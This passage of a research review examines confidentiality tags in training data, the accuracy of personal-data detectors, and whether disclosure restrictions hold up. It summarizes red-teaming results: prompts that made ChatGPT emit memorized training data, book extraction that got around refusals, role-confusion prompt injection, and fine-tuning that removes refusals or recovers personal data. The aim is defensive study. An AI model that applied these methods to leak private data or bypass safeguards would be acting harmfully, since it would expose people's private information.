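Licenses are the closest thing to confidentiality tags that people already attach to data on a large scale, since a license states who may use something and on what terms. Licenses should be easier to get right than confidentiality tags, because creators want others to see their licenses and most licenses fall into a few standard types.

In *The Data Provenance Initiative*, Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023) worked with legal experts to trace 1,858 fine-tuning datasets back to the terms their creators set, then compared those terms with the licenses listed on three popular websites. The table gives their counts for Hugging Face.

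| Terms the auditors found | Datasets | Site listed a restriction | Site listed no license | Site listed commercial use as allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-commercial or academic use only | 432 | 93 | 217 | 122 |
| Commercial use allowed | 856 | 3 | 677 | 176 |
| No license | 570 | 11 | 395 | 164 |

Of the 432 restricted datasets, the site listed a restriction for only 22% and presented 28% as free for commercial use. GitHub and Papers with Code also listed no license for about 70% of datasets. Mahari and colleagues think many of the wrong labels came from contributors who mistook the license on a project's code for a license on its data. Repackaging had also often hidden the original sources, so volunteers read about 500 academic papers to recover them.

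*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) found that labels also get lost as datasets are used in models and models in applications. Among datasets with a permissive label, 96.5% lacked the license text it refers to. When a dataset had both the text and a copyright notice, only 28% of the models trained on it kept the notice. When a model had both, only 6% of the applications that used it kept the notice. Of 152,246 models on Hugging Face, only 39,942 had an identifiable training dataset listed, either for the model itself or for one it was built on.

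These audits covered curated datasets, whose creators usually wanted credit. A line such as "internal, do not distribute" is less likely to survive on the open web, because a person who leaks a file has a reason to delete that line. Developers who want reliable source labels therefore need to record them at collection and keep them through every later step.

### Sensitivity depends on who shares what with whom

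Under the theory of contextual integrity, developed by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, people violate privacy when they share information outside the context in which others expected it to stay. Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, apply the theory to training data. It describes each act of sharing by five features, and changing any one of them can change what people expect. Here are the five for Okafor's line:

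| Feature | Inside Norland | On the forum |
|---|---|---|
| Person the information is about | Okafor | Okafor |
| Sender | Norland's personnel office | An anonymous poster |
| Recipient | Norland's dispatchers | Anyone |
| Type of information | Who answers a phone line | Who answers a phone line |
| Terms of sharing | For use at work | None that Norland agreed to |

The line itself gives only the person and the type of information, the two features that don't change. The forum's address gives some information about the new sender and recipients, but nothing in the crawl records the original sender and recipients or the terms. A label covering all five features would have to come from somebody who knew the document's history.

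Brown and colleagues argue that this problem is general. In one of their examples, Alice tells Bob about her divorce, and Bob mentions it to Charlie. Deleting Alice's messages would still leave the secret in Bob's messages. Bob also gives it away when he asks who will have custody of the children, although he doesn't mention a divorce.

For similar reasons, developers can't safely assume that information is public just because it appears often or is on an open web page. Employees may send a company's credit card number to each other many times, and more than 300 journalists exchanged messages about the Panama Papers, a leak of financial documents, for over a year before publishing. People also post some information on open web pages to violate somebody's privacy, as when they publish an enemy's home address.

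Recent audits have found a great deal of private material in public collections. Larson and Leach found sensitive personal data, such as home addresses and dates of birth, on 15,956 of the tobacco pages, including 2,342 US social security numbers. A source tag would correctly describe all of these pages as part of a public legal archive. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) examined DataComp CommonPool, a scrape of 12.8 billion images with captions, and found credit card and passport numbers. It estimated that at least 136,000 of the images show résumés. The paper also criticizes privacy laws that exempt publicly available information.

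Brown and colleagues conclude that developers should train language models only on text that people explicitly meant for the public. Part of their case, in 2022, was that models understood context poorly. Today's models understand it much better, but they still can't recover facts that the text leaves out. Their account also supports using tags, because people protect secrets by remembering them and judging when to share them, rather than by never learning them. A model would need some record of context to do the same.

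### How well does software find personal data?

Detectors can do the narrower job of finding text that looks like a name, a phone number or a medical condition. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on 1,000 synthetic records in 25 languages. The most sensitive items included health information, religion and criminal offenses. Recall is the share of real items that a detector finds, and precision is the share of its detections that are real. The F1 score combines the two, and a perfect score is 1.

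| Detector | F1, all items | Recall, most sensitive items |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio (Microsoft) | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| GLiNER | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.64 | 0.77 |

Presidio relies partly on fixed patterns, which work better for card numbers than for mentions of someone's religion. The two general language models did best but still missed about a quarter of the most sensitive items. Stronger models now exist and may miss fewer.

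People also found sensitivity hard to judge. When two annotators checked a sample of 510 items, they had little trouble with the type of information but disagreed more about whether its sensitivity was high, medium or low. Their agreement of 90.5% sounds high, but most items had the same rating, so they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

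Chance-corrected agreement between the annotators was 0.25, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This implies that they would have agreed about 87% of the time by chance, and they did only slightly better than that. The annotators followed written rules based mainly on the type of information, under which every phone number has medium sensitivity. Rating a phone number's sensitivity according to whose number it was would be even harder.

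A detector's accuracy also varies greatly with the type of information and the text. In *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026), Presidio detected email addresses perfectly and phone numbers almost perfectly, if phone numbers labeled as the wrong type are counted as found. Its precision and recall for locations were between 0.52 and 0.62. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) measured a precision of only 0.25 on transcripts of mathematics tutoring, which are full of numbers, so about three quarters of the detections were false.

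The figures for large corpora are the most relevant to pretraining. Subramani and colleagues ran their own detector over the entire Pile and checked a sample of the results by hand to estimate how many were correct.

| Type | Detections | Estimated real items | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 16.4 million | 12.6 million | 77% |
| IP addresses | 7.8 million | 4.4 million | 57% |
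| Phone numbers | 1.28 million | 0.28 million | 22% |

An earlier tool had a precision of nearly 0 on phone numbers. These counts also leave out whatever the detector missed, because the researchers checked only what it flagged.

*Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026) warns that detectors with good benchmark scores can still flag a lot of harmless text. It therefore compares detectors at a setting where each wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary conversations. At that rate, a billion harmless documents would still receive a million false labels.

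All these tests ask whether a string is a phone number, not whether the public may have it.

### What does labeling cost?

Labeling an entire corpus with a language model can take as much computing as training a small model. For example, Gao and colleagues tested topic labels written by a model with 8 billion weights. Writing the labels took 1,500 GPU hours, about as much computing as pretraining the 1.6-billion-weight model that used them.

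Castillo and colleagues used a 4-billion-parameter model to label the concepts in each short segment of their training text. Labeling took only 5% to 10% of their computing budget because they trained on the same 54 billion labeled tokens about nine times. They estimate that labeling enough text to train without repeating any would have taken about half as much computing as pretraining. The compressed dataset, including its labels, took up 2.7 terabytes.

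These ratios look worse than they would for a large model. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, and reading a token without training takes about two. If the labeling model has N_L weights and the model in training has N, one labeling pass costs this fraction of the training run:

2N_L / 6N = N_L / 3N

For Castillo and colleagues' models, the rule gives 4 / (3 × 3), or 44%, close to their estimate. For Gao and colleagues' models, it gives 167%, somewhat more than they reported, so the rule is only a rough guide. The table applies it to models of other sizes, assuming one pass over the same text for labeling and one for training.

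| Labeling model | Training 2 billion weights | Training 20 billion | Training 200 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights | 133% | 13% | 1.3% |
| 4 billion weights | 67% | 6.7% | 0.7% |
| 0.45 billion weights | 7.5% | 0.75% | 0.08% |

Computing cost therefore mainly limits researchers who train small models. A company training a very large model could afford to have a capable model read every page. But the estimate covers only reading each document individually. Finding every other page that contains the same fact is a separate search problem, and Norland's depot number would require it.

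### Can a cheap classifier learn from imperfect labels?

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) built a classifier small enough for the bottom row of that table. They labeled each token as medical or not so that they could filter the training text and keep medical knowledge out of a model. They did not study confidentiality, but their work shows how much a developer can do with small models and noisy labels.

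They first used a larger model, whose internal features they could match to medical subjects, to label a few million tokens. They then trained two small language models, one reading forward and the other backward, and fitted a simple classifier to their combined activations. Reading in both directions helps because a word such as "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security, depending on what comes before and after it. The final version, built from models with 224 million weights, reached an F1 score of 0.894 on web text, compared with 0.812 for a general-purpose model with 395 million weights.

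Labeling tokens rather than whole documents mattered because most documents were mixed. Only about 23% contained no medical tokens. A classifier that labeled whole documents marked 18% as medical, but only about half of the tokens in those documents were medical. This supports the earlier point that one tag per document can be too coarse.

To measure the effect of bad labels, Rathi and Radford flipped some of the classifier's labels at random before filtering. If a classifier is right with probability a and a label flips with probability r, the error rate is

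e = (1 − a)(1 − r) + ar

The classifier's error rate was 11% before any labels were flipped and about 19% with a tenth of them flipped. When the error rate was low, small increases made filtering much less effective, but each further increase had a smaller effect.

Two other results are more encouraging. A developer with a poor classifier can lower its threshold to catch nearly all the medical text, along with some harmless text. Large enough models still learned most other subjects from what remained, though they did somewhat worse on everything. Token classifiers trained only on document or sentence labels worked almost as well as those trained on token labels, so a developer could start from coarse labels, such as a list of sites that host leaks.

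Confidential text is harder for such a classifier to identify than medical text, because confidential text has no common vocabulary. Medical text uses medical words, so a classifier can correct some of the errors in its training labels by learning what the correctly labeled text has in common. Lowering the threshold would catch more secrets, but it would also systematically flag public contact pages that look like staff lists.

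A classifier may also rely on marks of origin that happen to correlate with a label. Larson and Leach classified the tobacco documents into 16 types with 69% accuracy using only the litigation codes stamped on the pages. When they removed the codes, a leading model's accuracy fell by 11 points. A classifier for confidential documents might similarly learn to recognize letterheads and "internal" stamps, and then miss Okafor's line if somebody pasted it into a forum post.

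The same audit found wrong labels on about 10.5% of the pages, ranging from 1.5% of résumés to 31.3% of letters. The collection's creators had never published definitions of its categories, so Larson and Leach had to write some before they could count errors. Anyone who labels text as "confidential" will also need a written definition, and probably many worked examples.

Developers can also plan for the labels to be incomplete. *Provably Confidential Language Modelling* (Zhao, Li and Wang, 2022) showed that attackers could extract secrets from a model whose training protected only the tokens labeled as sensitive, because the labels missed some secrets. The paper's method uses two labelers. One masks the text it labels as sensitive. The other flags text much more readily, and the sentences it flags go through differentially private training, which adds noise to the model's updates.

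Zhao and colleagues measure protection by comparing the trained model with one that saw a mask in place of the secret. Suppose that the noisy training alone keeps the probability of any output within a factor of e^ε, apart from a small allowance, and that the masking labeler misses a fraction γ of secrets. For a secret drawn at random, the combined limit is

ε′ = log(1 + γ(e^ε − 1))

With ε = 1 and a labeler that misses a tenth of the secrets (γ = 0.1), the factor falls from 2.72 to 1.17. This is an average over all secrets, so the missed ones still have only the weaker protection, a factor of 2.72. The method also keeps the model from learning the secrets, whereas a confidentiality tag would let it learn them and decide later whether to reveal them.

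### Who assigns the label, and what if it changes?

Norland knows that its staff list is confidential, but it did not upload the list and may not know where the copies are. The forum could label its own pages but has little reason to. The developer can see all the copies but doesn't know what Norland agreed with its staff. Okafor may object to the disclosure more than anyone, but has no control over what others write. Brown and colleagues found an email from the energy company Enron in which an employee shared his wife's social security number with a colleague. The wife could not have labeled that message, and asking the employee for consent would not have protected her.

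These parties may also disagree, so a developer needs a rule for conflicts. When a dataset had several licenses, Mahari and colleagues classified it by the strictest. Applied to confidentiality, that rule would label Norland's public depot number secret as soon as a thief posted a list containing it. Under the most permissive rule, any secret would count as public once somebody leaked it. Neither rule works unless the developer also records which sources had the right to publish which statement.

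Labels can also go out of date. The findings of the Panama Papers investigation were secret while the journalists worked and public afterwards, but the names of their sources should stay secret. Mahari and colleagues mention a language model whose developer revised its license after release. If Norland later publishes its staff list, a developer can quickly correct the tag in the database, but the model's weights will still reflect the old tag, and the model would keep refusing needlessly. A change from public to confidential is worse, because the model would keep disclosing something that has since become private.

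Correcting the labels partway through training may not help much either. Rathi and Radford found that starting to filter data 40% of the way through training was about ten times less effective than filtering from the start. They were filtering to remove knowledge, so the figure may not apply to tags, but early labeling errors could be similarly hard to undo.

A source tag is less likely to become outdated than a sensitivity tag, because where and when a document was collected doesn't change even if its confidentiality does. This also favors the design described earlier, in which a model recalls the source and software looks up the current terms of sharing.

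### Do the labels point to the secrets?

Someone who stole a corpus with accurate confidentiality tags could find its most sensitive passages by searching for the tag. A developer can reduce this risk by storing the tags separately from the text and leaving them out of any version it publishes, but it has to combine the two during training.

Removing a secret can similarly reveal that it existed. Zhao and colleagues' definition of confidentiality protects a secret's content but not the fact that it exists. For example, "My social security number is" followed by a mask still reveals that somebody entered one. They require their method to treat every sentence containing a mask as sensitive, since the surrounding words may help an attacker.

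Larson and Leach avoided visible marks by replacing each sensitive item with an invented but plausible one. The replacements changed none of a document classifier's predictions on 445 résumés, and readers can't easily tell which details are real. This method suits names and dates of birth better than working phone numbers, since an invented number may belong to someone. It also trains the model on false information, so it doesn't work for a developer who wants authorized users to get the real answer. That developer has to keep the secret in the training text next to a label, which will identify the secret to an attacker as well as to the model.

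## Do disclosure restrictions hold up against adversarial prompts?

Disclosure restrictions in deployed models often fail against prompts designed to bypass them. Researchers have extracted personal data and nearly whole books from commercial chat models. A restriction may be harder to bypass if it reaches the model through a channel that users can't write to, but the experiments that support this idea tested control over the topic of a reply, not the protection of confidential information.

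### ChatGPT in 2023

Training a chat model not to recite memorized text can hide that text without removing it, as Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*. They studied gpt-3.5-turbo, a model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI had not published the model's training data, so the researchers compared its output with nine terabytes of web text and counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens.

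With ordinary prompts, only 0.02% of the tokens the chat model generated belonged to such matches, compared with about 0.85% for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related model that OpenAI had not tuned for conversation. The researchers then found a kind of prompt that made the chat model drop its conversational style and emit training text about 150 times as often. For $200, they recovered over 10,000 different passages. In a check of 15,000 outputs, 16.9% contained memorized personal information.

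They also took the 1,000 longest passages they had recovered and gave the chat model all but the last 50 tokens of each. It completed only 3.5% exactly, although it had produced all of them before. The sibling completed 75%. A developer who tested the chat model in this standard way would have missed most of what it had memorized.

Nasr and colleagues told OpenAI about the problem, worked with the company on a fix and waited 90 days before publishing. Their method did not work on the other production models they tried. But blocking one kind of prompt leaves the passages in the weights. Ha, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* that a refusal hides the link between a person and a fact, but a prompt that disrupts the refusal can still expose it. A model that has learned to refuse questions about Okafor's line may therefore still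 reveal the number.

### Newer production models

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model a short opening from a book and tried to recover the rest. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. The table shows their best-known result, for the first Harry Potter novel.

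| Model | Share of book recovered | Longest passage, in words | Did the researchers have to get around a refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | Yes |

These figures can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers used different settings for each. They mostly chose books that another model was known to have memorized heavily, yet most attempts recovered 10% of a book or less. As a control, they tried a novel published after all four models had finished training, and every attempt failed.

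GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter, but a more intensive procedure revealed other passages it had memorized. Gemini's filter against reciting copyrighted text sometimes interrupted the output but did not prevent the result in the table.

Ahmed and colleagues notified the four companies on September 9, 2025, and all but xAI acknowledged the report. By late November, Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat interface. On December 9, the procedure still worked on some of the systems. All four models are now more than a year old, so these percentages may not apply to their successors.

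We can't judge from the results for books how easily someone could extract Okafor's line, because a famous novel appears many times in training data, while a leaked staff list may appear only a few times. A 100-word minimum would also miss a phone number.

Ha and colleagues used plain questions to ask Llama 3.2, an open model, for short facts about 28 public figures. It gave a precise birthday every time, an email address in 58% of cases and a home address in 54%. But the paper describes the email and home addresses as "consistent", which doesn't mean they are correct, since a model can repeat the same wrong address. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) avoids this problem by checking outputs against the training data. Given 5,000 prompts that named nobody, the older open model GPT-J-6B produced an average of 374 different email addresses that were in its training data.

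### Why a tag in the prompt is a weak barrier

If a developer puts a confidentiality tag in the prompt, the model processes the tag and the user's words as one sequence of tokens, so a user may be able to imitate the tag or write text that influences the output more than the tag does.

Developers can make a tag harder to imitate by using a special token that users can't enter. OpenAI already blocks users from entering the token that marks the end of a document, as Nasr and colleagues mention. This kind of block may matter because a special token can help draw out text that appeared with it in training. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) used tokens that developers introduce after pretraining, and many of the outputs matched training examples from that later stage exactly or very closely. This supports the earlier concern that a "confidential" tag could help a user draw out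 confidential text. The block doesn't work on open models, because anyone who runs one on their own computer can enter any token.

Blocking the token doesn't prevent a user from outweighing it. Suppose a model has learned that the "public" tag is right 999 times in 1,000. The tag alone then gives odds of 999 to 1, or about 6.9 nats, that the text is public. If each token the user writes is 0.2 nats likelier in a confidential document, and the tag's errors don't depend on the wording, then after n tokens

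log [p(public | tag, text) / p(confidential | tag, text)] ≈ 6.9 − 0.2n

The odds are even after about 35 tokens. Real models give a lot of weight to style, whereas a model that had learned to treat the tag as infallible would not shift at all.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured this in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. In chat models, markers can show whether text comes from the operator, the user, a tool such as a web browser, or the model's own reasoning. The researchers put identical web text inside each kind of marker and trained a classifier to identify the marker from the model's internal activations. Because the text was always the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the marker.

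The researchers then applied the classifier to a conversation about gardening. It gave the model's reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning when the markers were correct, 83% when there were none, and 85% when the researchers marked the whole conversation as the user's. The style of the text determined how the model represented it, and the markers made almost no difference.

Attacks that exploited this confusion succeeded about 60% of the time against six models that had resisted nearly all standard attacks. Rewriting the same content in a different style cut the success rate from 61% to 10%. In a separate set of 1,000 attempts to make an agent send private data to an outsider, the success rate ranged from 2% where the measured confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. That data was in a file the agent could open, not in the model's weights.

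### A control channel that users can't write to

Castillo and colleagues designed their MANCELLE models to keep control signals separate from text. Each model's encoder reads a list of features that the next stretch of text should or should not have. Its decoder uses the encoder's output and the preceding text to predict the next token. Information flows only from the encoder to the decoder, so the user's text can't change how the encoder represents a feature.

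The larger model, MANCELLE-3B, has a vocabulary of 844 features, which come from a sparse autoencoder that the researchers applied to a Gemma model. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's internal activations into parts that people can often interpret. In pretraining, each segment of about 256 tokens came with some of the features it contained and some it lacked. The researchers also cut the training documents at 15% of the segment boundaries and shuffled the continuations. This made the preceding text less useful for predicting what came next, which encouraged the model to rely on the features, as the information argument predicts.

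The test covered 50 concepts, such as terms about electrical circuits, each paired with ten unrelated instructions. The model had to follow each instruction while bringing in the concept, and a language model scored how strongly the concept appeared, from 0 to 2. Automated attackers then added text to the instruction to remove the concept from the reply while keeping the reply fluent. One attacker searched through up to eight proposals for each concept, and another was a language model trained for the task. A third had access to the model's weights and optimized the numerical vectors that normally represent words in its input.

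For comparison, Qwen2.5-3B and SmolLM3-3B received the concept as an instruction in the prompt. The researchers also attacked the Pythia model described earlier, which they had fine-tuned on steered conversations with the concept named in the prompt. They attacked a second version of it that received a list of features instead of the concept's name. In the table, a concept counts as broken if its score fell by at least 0.5 without a similar loss of fluency. The totals of broken concepts include only those that the model expressed well before the attack.

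| Model and source of control | Score before search | Score after search | Share kept | Concepts broken by trained attacker | Share kept against optimized vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANCELLE-3B, features from examples | 1.33 | 1.23 | 92% | 2 of 37 | 81% |
| MANCELLE-3B, features from a description | 1.16 | 1.02 | 88% | 1 of 33 | 81% |
| Pythia, fine-tuned with instructions | 1.66 | 1.41 | 85% | 21 of 47 | 33% |
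| Pythia, fine-tuned with feature lists | 1.26 | 0.92 | 73% | 11 of 33 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompt only | 1.24 | 0.32 | 26% | 37 of 39 | 45% |
| SmolLM3-3B, prompt only | 1.22 | 0.24 | 19% | 36 of 38 | 34% |

Replies score about 0.3 even without steering, so the search removed almost all the steering from Qwen and SmolLM. Pythia, fine-tuned with instructions, kept a smaller share of its score than MANCELLE did but still ended higher, at 1.41 compared with 1.23. Much of the resistance to this first attack may therefore come from training on steered conversations, which doesn't require a separate channel. The evidence for the channel comes mainly from the stronger attacks. Against optimized vectors, Pythia's score fell to 0.56, while MANCELLE's fell only to 1.06.

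When nobody sets the channel's features, MANCELLE predicts them from the text so far, and the researchers acknowledge that an attacker might be able to manipulate those predictions. They attacked the model at its highest steering strength, where the chosen concept determines the reply's features, so they probably barely tested this possible weakness.

### The smaller model, and what the channel costs

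MANCELLE-3B differs from the other models tested in training data and many other ways, so Castillo and colleagues also trained MANCELLE-400M (412 million weights) and an ordinary decoder (399 million weights) on the same data and compared them. After each attack, MANCELLE-400M scored between 1.25 and 1.50, while the best method on the ordinary model scored at most 0.83.

This shows that the channel makes steering stronger, but it is weaker evidence that the channel makes steering harder to undo. No method on the ordinary model scored above 0.91 even before the attacks, but these methods kept about as large a share of their scores under attack as MANCELLE-400M did. The researchers suspect that models this small follow instructions too poorly for some attacks to work. They also report no results at this size for an ordinary model fine-tuned to follow a concept in its prompt, which was the strongest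 rival at the larger size.

The MANCELLE models are generally weaker than the models they were compared with. On a combined measure of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, MANCELLE-3B scored 0.317, compared with 0.338 for Pythia and about 0.43 for Qwen and SmolLM. The researchers attribute this to repeating the training data, which they did partly to limit labeling costs. Repetition probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because MANCELLE-400M scored 0.154, while an ordinary model of similar size, also trained on repeated data, scored 0.221.

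The protection also fails if an attacker can alter the model's internal activations. When the third attacker could write vectors into 14 of MANCELLE-3B's layers, the model kept only 28% of its concept score. Many of those vectors had values outside the range that real words produce, so a typed prompt could not reproduce this attack. In another test, subtracting the direction associated with a concept from the model's activations removed up to 39% of the concept score while the replies stayed mostly fluent, which is about average for the methods compared. Both attacks require the model's weights, and an attacker who has them could also retrain the model.

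### Steering is not secrecy

None of these experiments tested whether MANCELLE can withhold confidential information. The attackers tried to stop the model from mentioning a subject, whereas someone who wants Okafor's number is trying to make it state a particular fact. The model can omit electrical circuits from a few replies and still get a good average score, but a single reply containing the number discloses it. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of revealing the number.

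In the test closest to withholding information, the researchers steered models away from a concept. Reversing the usual signal worked better on MANCELLE than on the comparison models and reduced fluency less. But when the researchers described in words what the model should avoid, the software that turns descriptions into features steered it toward the concept instead. An operator who entered "do not discuss staff phone numbers" might therefore make the model more likely to discuss them. The attacks described above did not test whether a user could bring back a concept the channel was suppressing.

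The features describe only content, so a channel for confidentiality would need to carry the user's access rights instead, and the model would need to have learned which facts those rights cover. Otherwise, a user who can't change the signal could still get the confidential number by asking for it.

### What would a disclosure test need?

A developer could start a test of secrecy with the invented companies described earlier, whose facts are labeled public or confidential at random. The developer would train one model with the labels in the text and another with the same labels in a separate channel to isolate the effect of the channel. A third model, trained without labels, would show whether the facts can be extracted at all, since a model that had never learned Okafor's number would also appear to keep it secret.

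The test would also need facts about similar companies that the model never saw in training. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) argues that a claim of extraction is valid only if the model produces the training text more readily than comparable text it never saw. Capable models asked to repeat a passage, for example, copy both kinds equally well. The comparison matters even more for short secrets, because a model might guess one correctly without having been trained on it.

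Evaluators should let attackers adapt to each model's defenses, and should count a secret as leaked if any attempt reveals it. Software would compare each answer with the planted secret. Evaluators should also keep counting how often the model wrongly refuses to share public facts during the attacks.

With a separate channel, security depends partly on whoever controls that channel. If a caller can log in as Okafor's supervisor, the software will send the model a genuine signal that the caller may have the number, and the model will be right to obey it. The same risk exists when a developer assigns labels for training. A thief could pose as Norland and ask the developer to mark the staff list public, or a company could get an embarrassing public record marked confidential.

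Ha and colleagues face a similar problem with their method, which changes what a model says about a person at that person's request. They assume that an outside body has already confirmed who is asking and that the request is legitimate, and they leave how to do this to future work. They also warn that bad actors could use such a method to put false information into a model. A disclosure test should therefore include forged requests and stolen logins, and record how many of them change a label or an access right.

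## Do disclosure restrictions survive fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning a model often weakens or breaks its disclosure restrictions, even when the data is harmless. Fine-tuned models have also reproduced long book passages that chat models don't normally output, and facts that researchers had tried to make them forget. Restrictions built in during pretraining may last longer, but the evidence comes from small models and concerns harmful requests and moral choices. None of these studies fine-tuned a model pretrained with confidentiality tags and then measured what it leaked.

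### Why is a restriction easier to remove than a fact?

A disclosure restriction usually changes whether the model gives an answer but leaves the answer in its weights. Suppose a model knows that Okafor's phone number is 555-0142 but has learned to refuse when asked for it. Choosing whether to answer takes at most 1 bit of information, while specifying a random seven-digit number takes about 23. Training on unrelated text can easily reverse the refusal, but if the weights didn't already contain the number, the model would have only a 1 in 10 million chance of producing it. If the correct number appears after such training, it was almost certainly in the weights already.

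Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, looked for this pattern in open chat models with 7 and 8 billion weights. At the start of a reply to a harmful request, they computed

m = (highest logit of a refusing word) − (highest logit of a complying word)

The model tends to refuse when m is positive. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the logits for refusing words still rose through the model's layers, but those for complying words rose higher. Copying the final layer's activation from the original model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the original margin. A high figure is expected here, because the final activation almost determines the next word whatever happened in earlier layers.

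Their repair experiments are better evidence that the training had not erased the tendency to refuse. Further training on just ten safety examples brought harmful compliance back to 0%. Even without more training, starting each reply with "I'm sorry" cut the rate from 59.6% to 2.1% in one model, but only from 85.7% to 34.9% in another.

### When harmless fine-tuning weakens a restriction

Guo and colleagues measured how often the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 complied with harmful requests before and after fine-tuning on ordinary instructions. They also tested two versions they had first given extra training in refusing.

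| Version | Before | 100 examples, all weights | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released chat model | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| With 256 extra safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 24.5% | 58.8% |
| With about 10,000 extra safety examples | 0% | 59.6% | 11.0% | 31.2% |

Fine-tuning also reduced the model's knowledge, but less than it reduced refusals. On MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, the released model's score fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after all its weights were fine-tuned on 100 examples. LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged, preserved refusals well at first but much less after 5,000 examples.

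Guo and colleagues used two methods to choose the 100 training examples that conflicted least with safety. Models fine-tuned on these examples still complied with more than half of the harmful requests. Screening out the worst examples would therefore not have been enough to prevent this kind of failure, which some researchers blame on a few unusual examples that conflict with safety.

Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to confidentiality in *Privacy Collapse*. They created 3,000 office-assistant conversations in two versions. In one, the assistant asked before using information from the user's emails and files, and in the other it used whatever was relevant without asking. Both behaviors were appropriate in that setting. They then tested whether fine-tuned models could judge when to share personal information in unrelated situations. Training on the cautious version lowered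 accuracy by less than 1.5%. Training on the other version lowered it by an average of 70% relative to each model's original accuracy, and by 98% for GPT-4o mini.

Real training data had smaller effects. Fine-tuning on conversations about emotions lowered accuracy by 20% to 24%, and fine-tuning on customer-support conversations lowered it by 17% to 19%. Norland might cause the same problem by fine-tuning a model to help its customers, even if the training data contained nothing confidential. The usual safety tests might not reveal the problem, because the models' scores on them changed by at most 2% in these experiments. However, the confidential information was in the prompt or in a record of earlier conversations, so the results don't show whether the models would also reveal more from their weights.

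Fine-tuning can weaken refusals and privacy separately. Goel and colleagues found almost no loss of privacy after fine-tuning on school mathematics, but *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training on the same collection of problems substantially weakened refusals in two other models. The models and training methods differed, so we can't compare the effects directly, but a developer would need to test both refusals and privacy.

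Fine-tuning can also make memorized text harder to extract. In *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (2025), researchers recovered 54.9% of the extractable pretraining samples from StarCoder2-15B, a code model, before fine-tuning and 23.5% after. *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (2026) found that self-training roughly halved the number of code passages researchers could extract from two Pythia models. These models had not learned to withhold anything, so fine-tuning had no restriction to remove. In a model with a restriction, the same training could weaken both the memory and the restriction, and whether leaks became more common would depend on how much each weakened.

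### When somebody fine-tunes a model to recover content

People can deliberately fine-tune a model to extract content it has memorized. In *The Janus Interface* (2023), Chen, Yan and colleagues fine-tuned models on a few known pairs of names and personal details, then asked for other people's details. With as few as ten examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave nearly 70% of the email addresses they tested. From GPT-2 models, they recovered up to 35% of the email addresses in a collection from Enron, but only about 2% of the social security numbers in another dataset. Company email addresses often follow a pattern, so the models may have guessed some of them. Guessing is unlikely to explain all the results, because the method worked best when the examples were real records from the pretraining data.

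Later work recovered ordinary training text from models that had learned not to recite it. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025) recovered thousands of training examples from commercial models using two methods, one of which was fine-tuning. *Retracing the Past* (2025) combined fine-tuning with another technique and reported extraction rates of up to 18.8% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model.

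In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test on books. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full passages, then gave the models summaries of books that were not in the fine-tuning data. They collected 100 attempts at each excerpt. They counted a word of the book as covered if any attempt reproduced it within a run of at least five matching words, after removing phrases already in the summary.

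Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o reproduced 7.4% of the average book, and no copied passage was longer than 26 words. After fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels alone, the three models reproduced an average of 48.5% of books by other authors, with a maximum of around 90%. The longest passages exceeded 460 words.

In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) argues that the coverage figures are not valid evidence of memorization. Cooper, who also worked on the earlier extraction of books from commercial models, notes that researchers usually require a match of about 37 words. The coverage figures count matches as short as five words, which a capable model can produce by chance or by rearranging a detailed summary. In one of Liu and colleagues' controls, fine-tuning GPT-4o on synthetic stories raised its coverage of *The Handmaid's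 Tale* from 6.3% to 19.4%, although the longest copied passage stayed at 18 words. Cooper also notes that Liu and colleagues didn't run the whole procedure on books published after the models' training.

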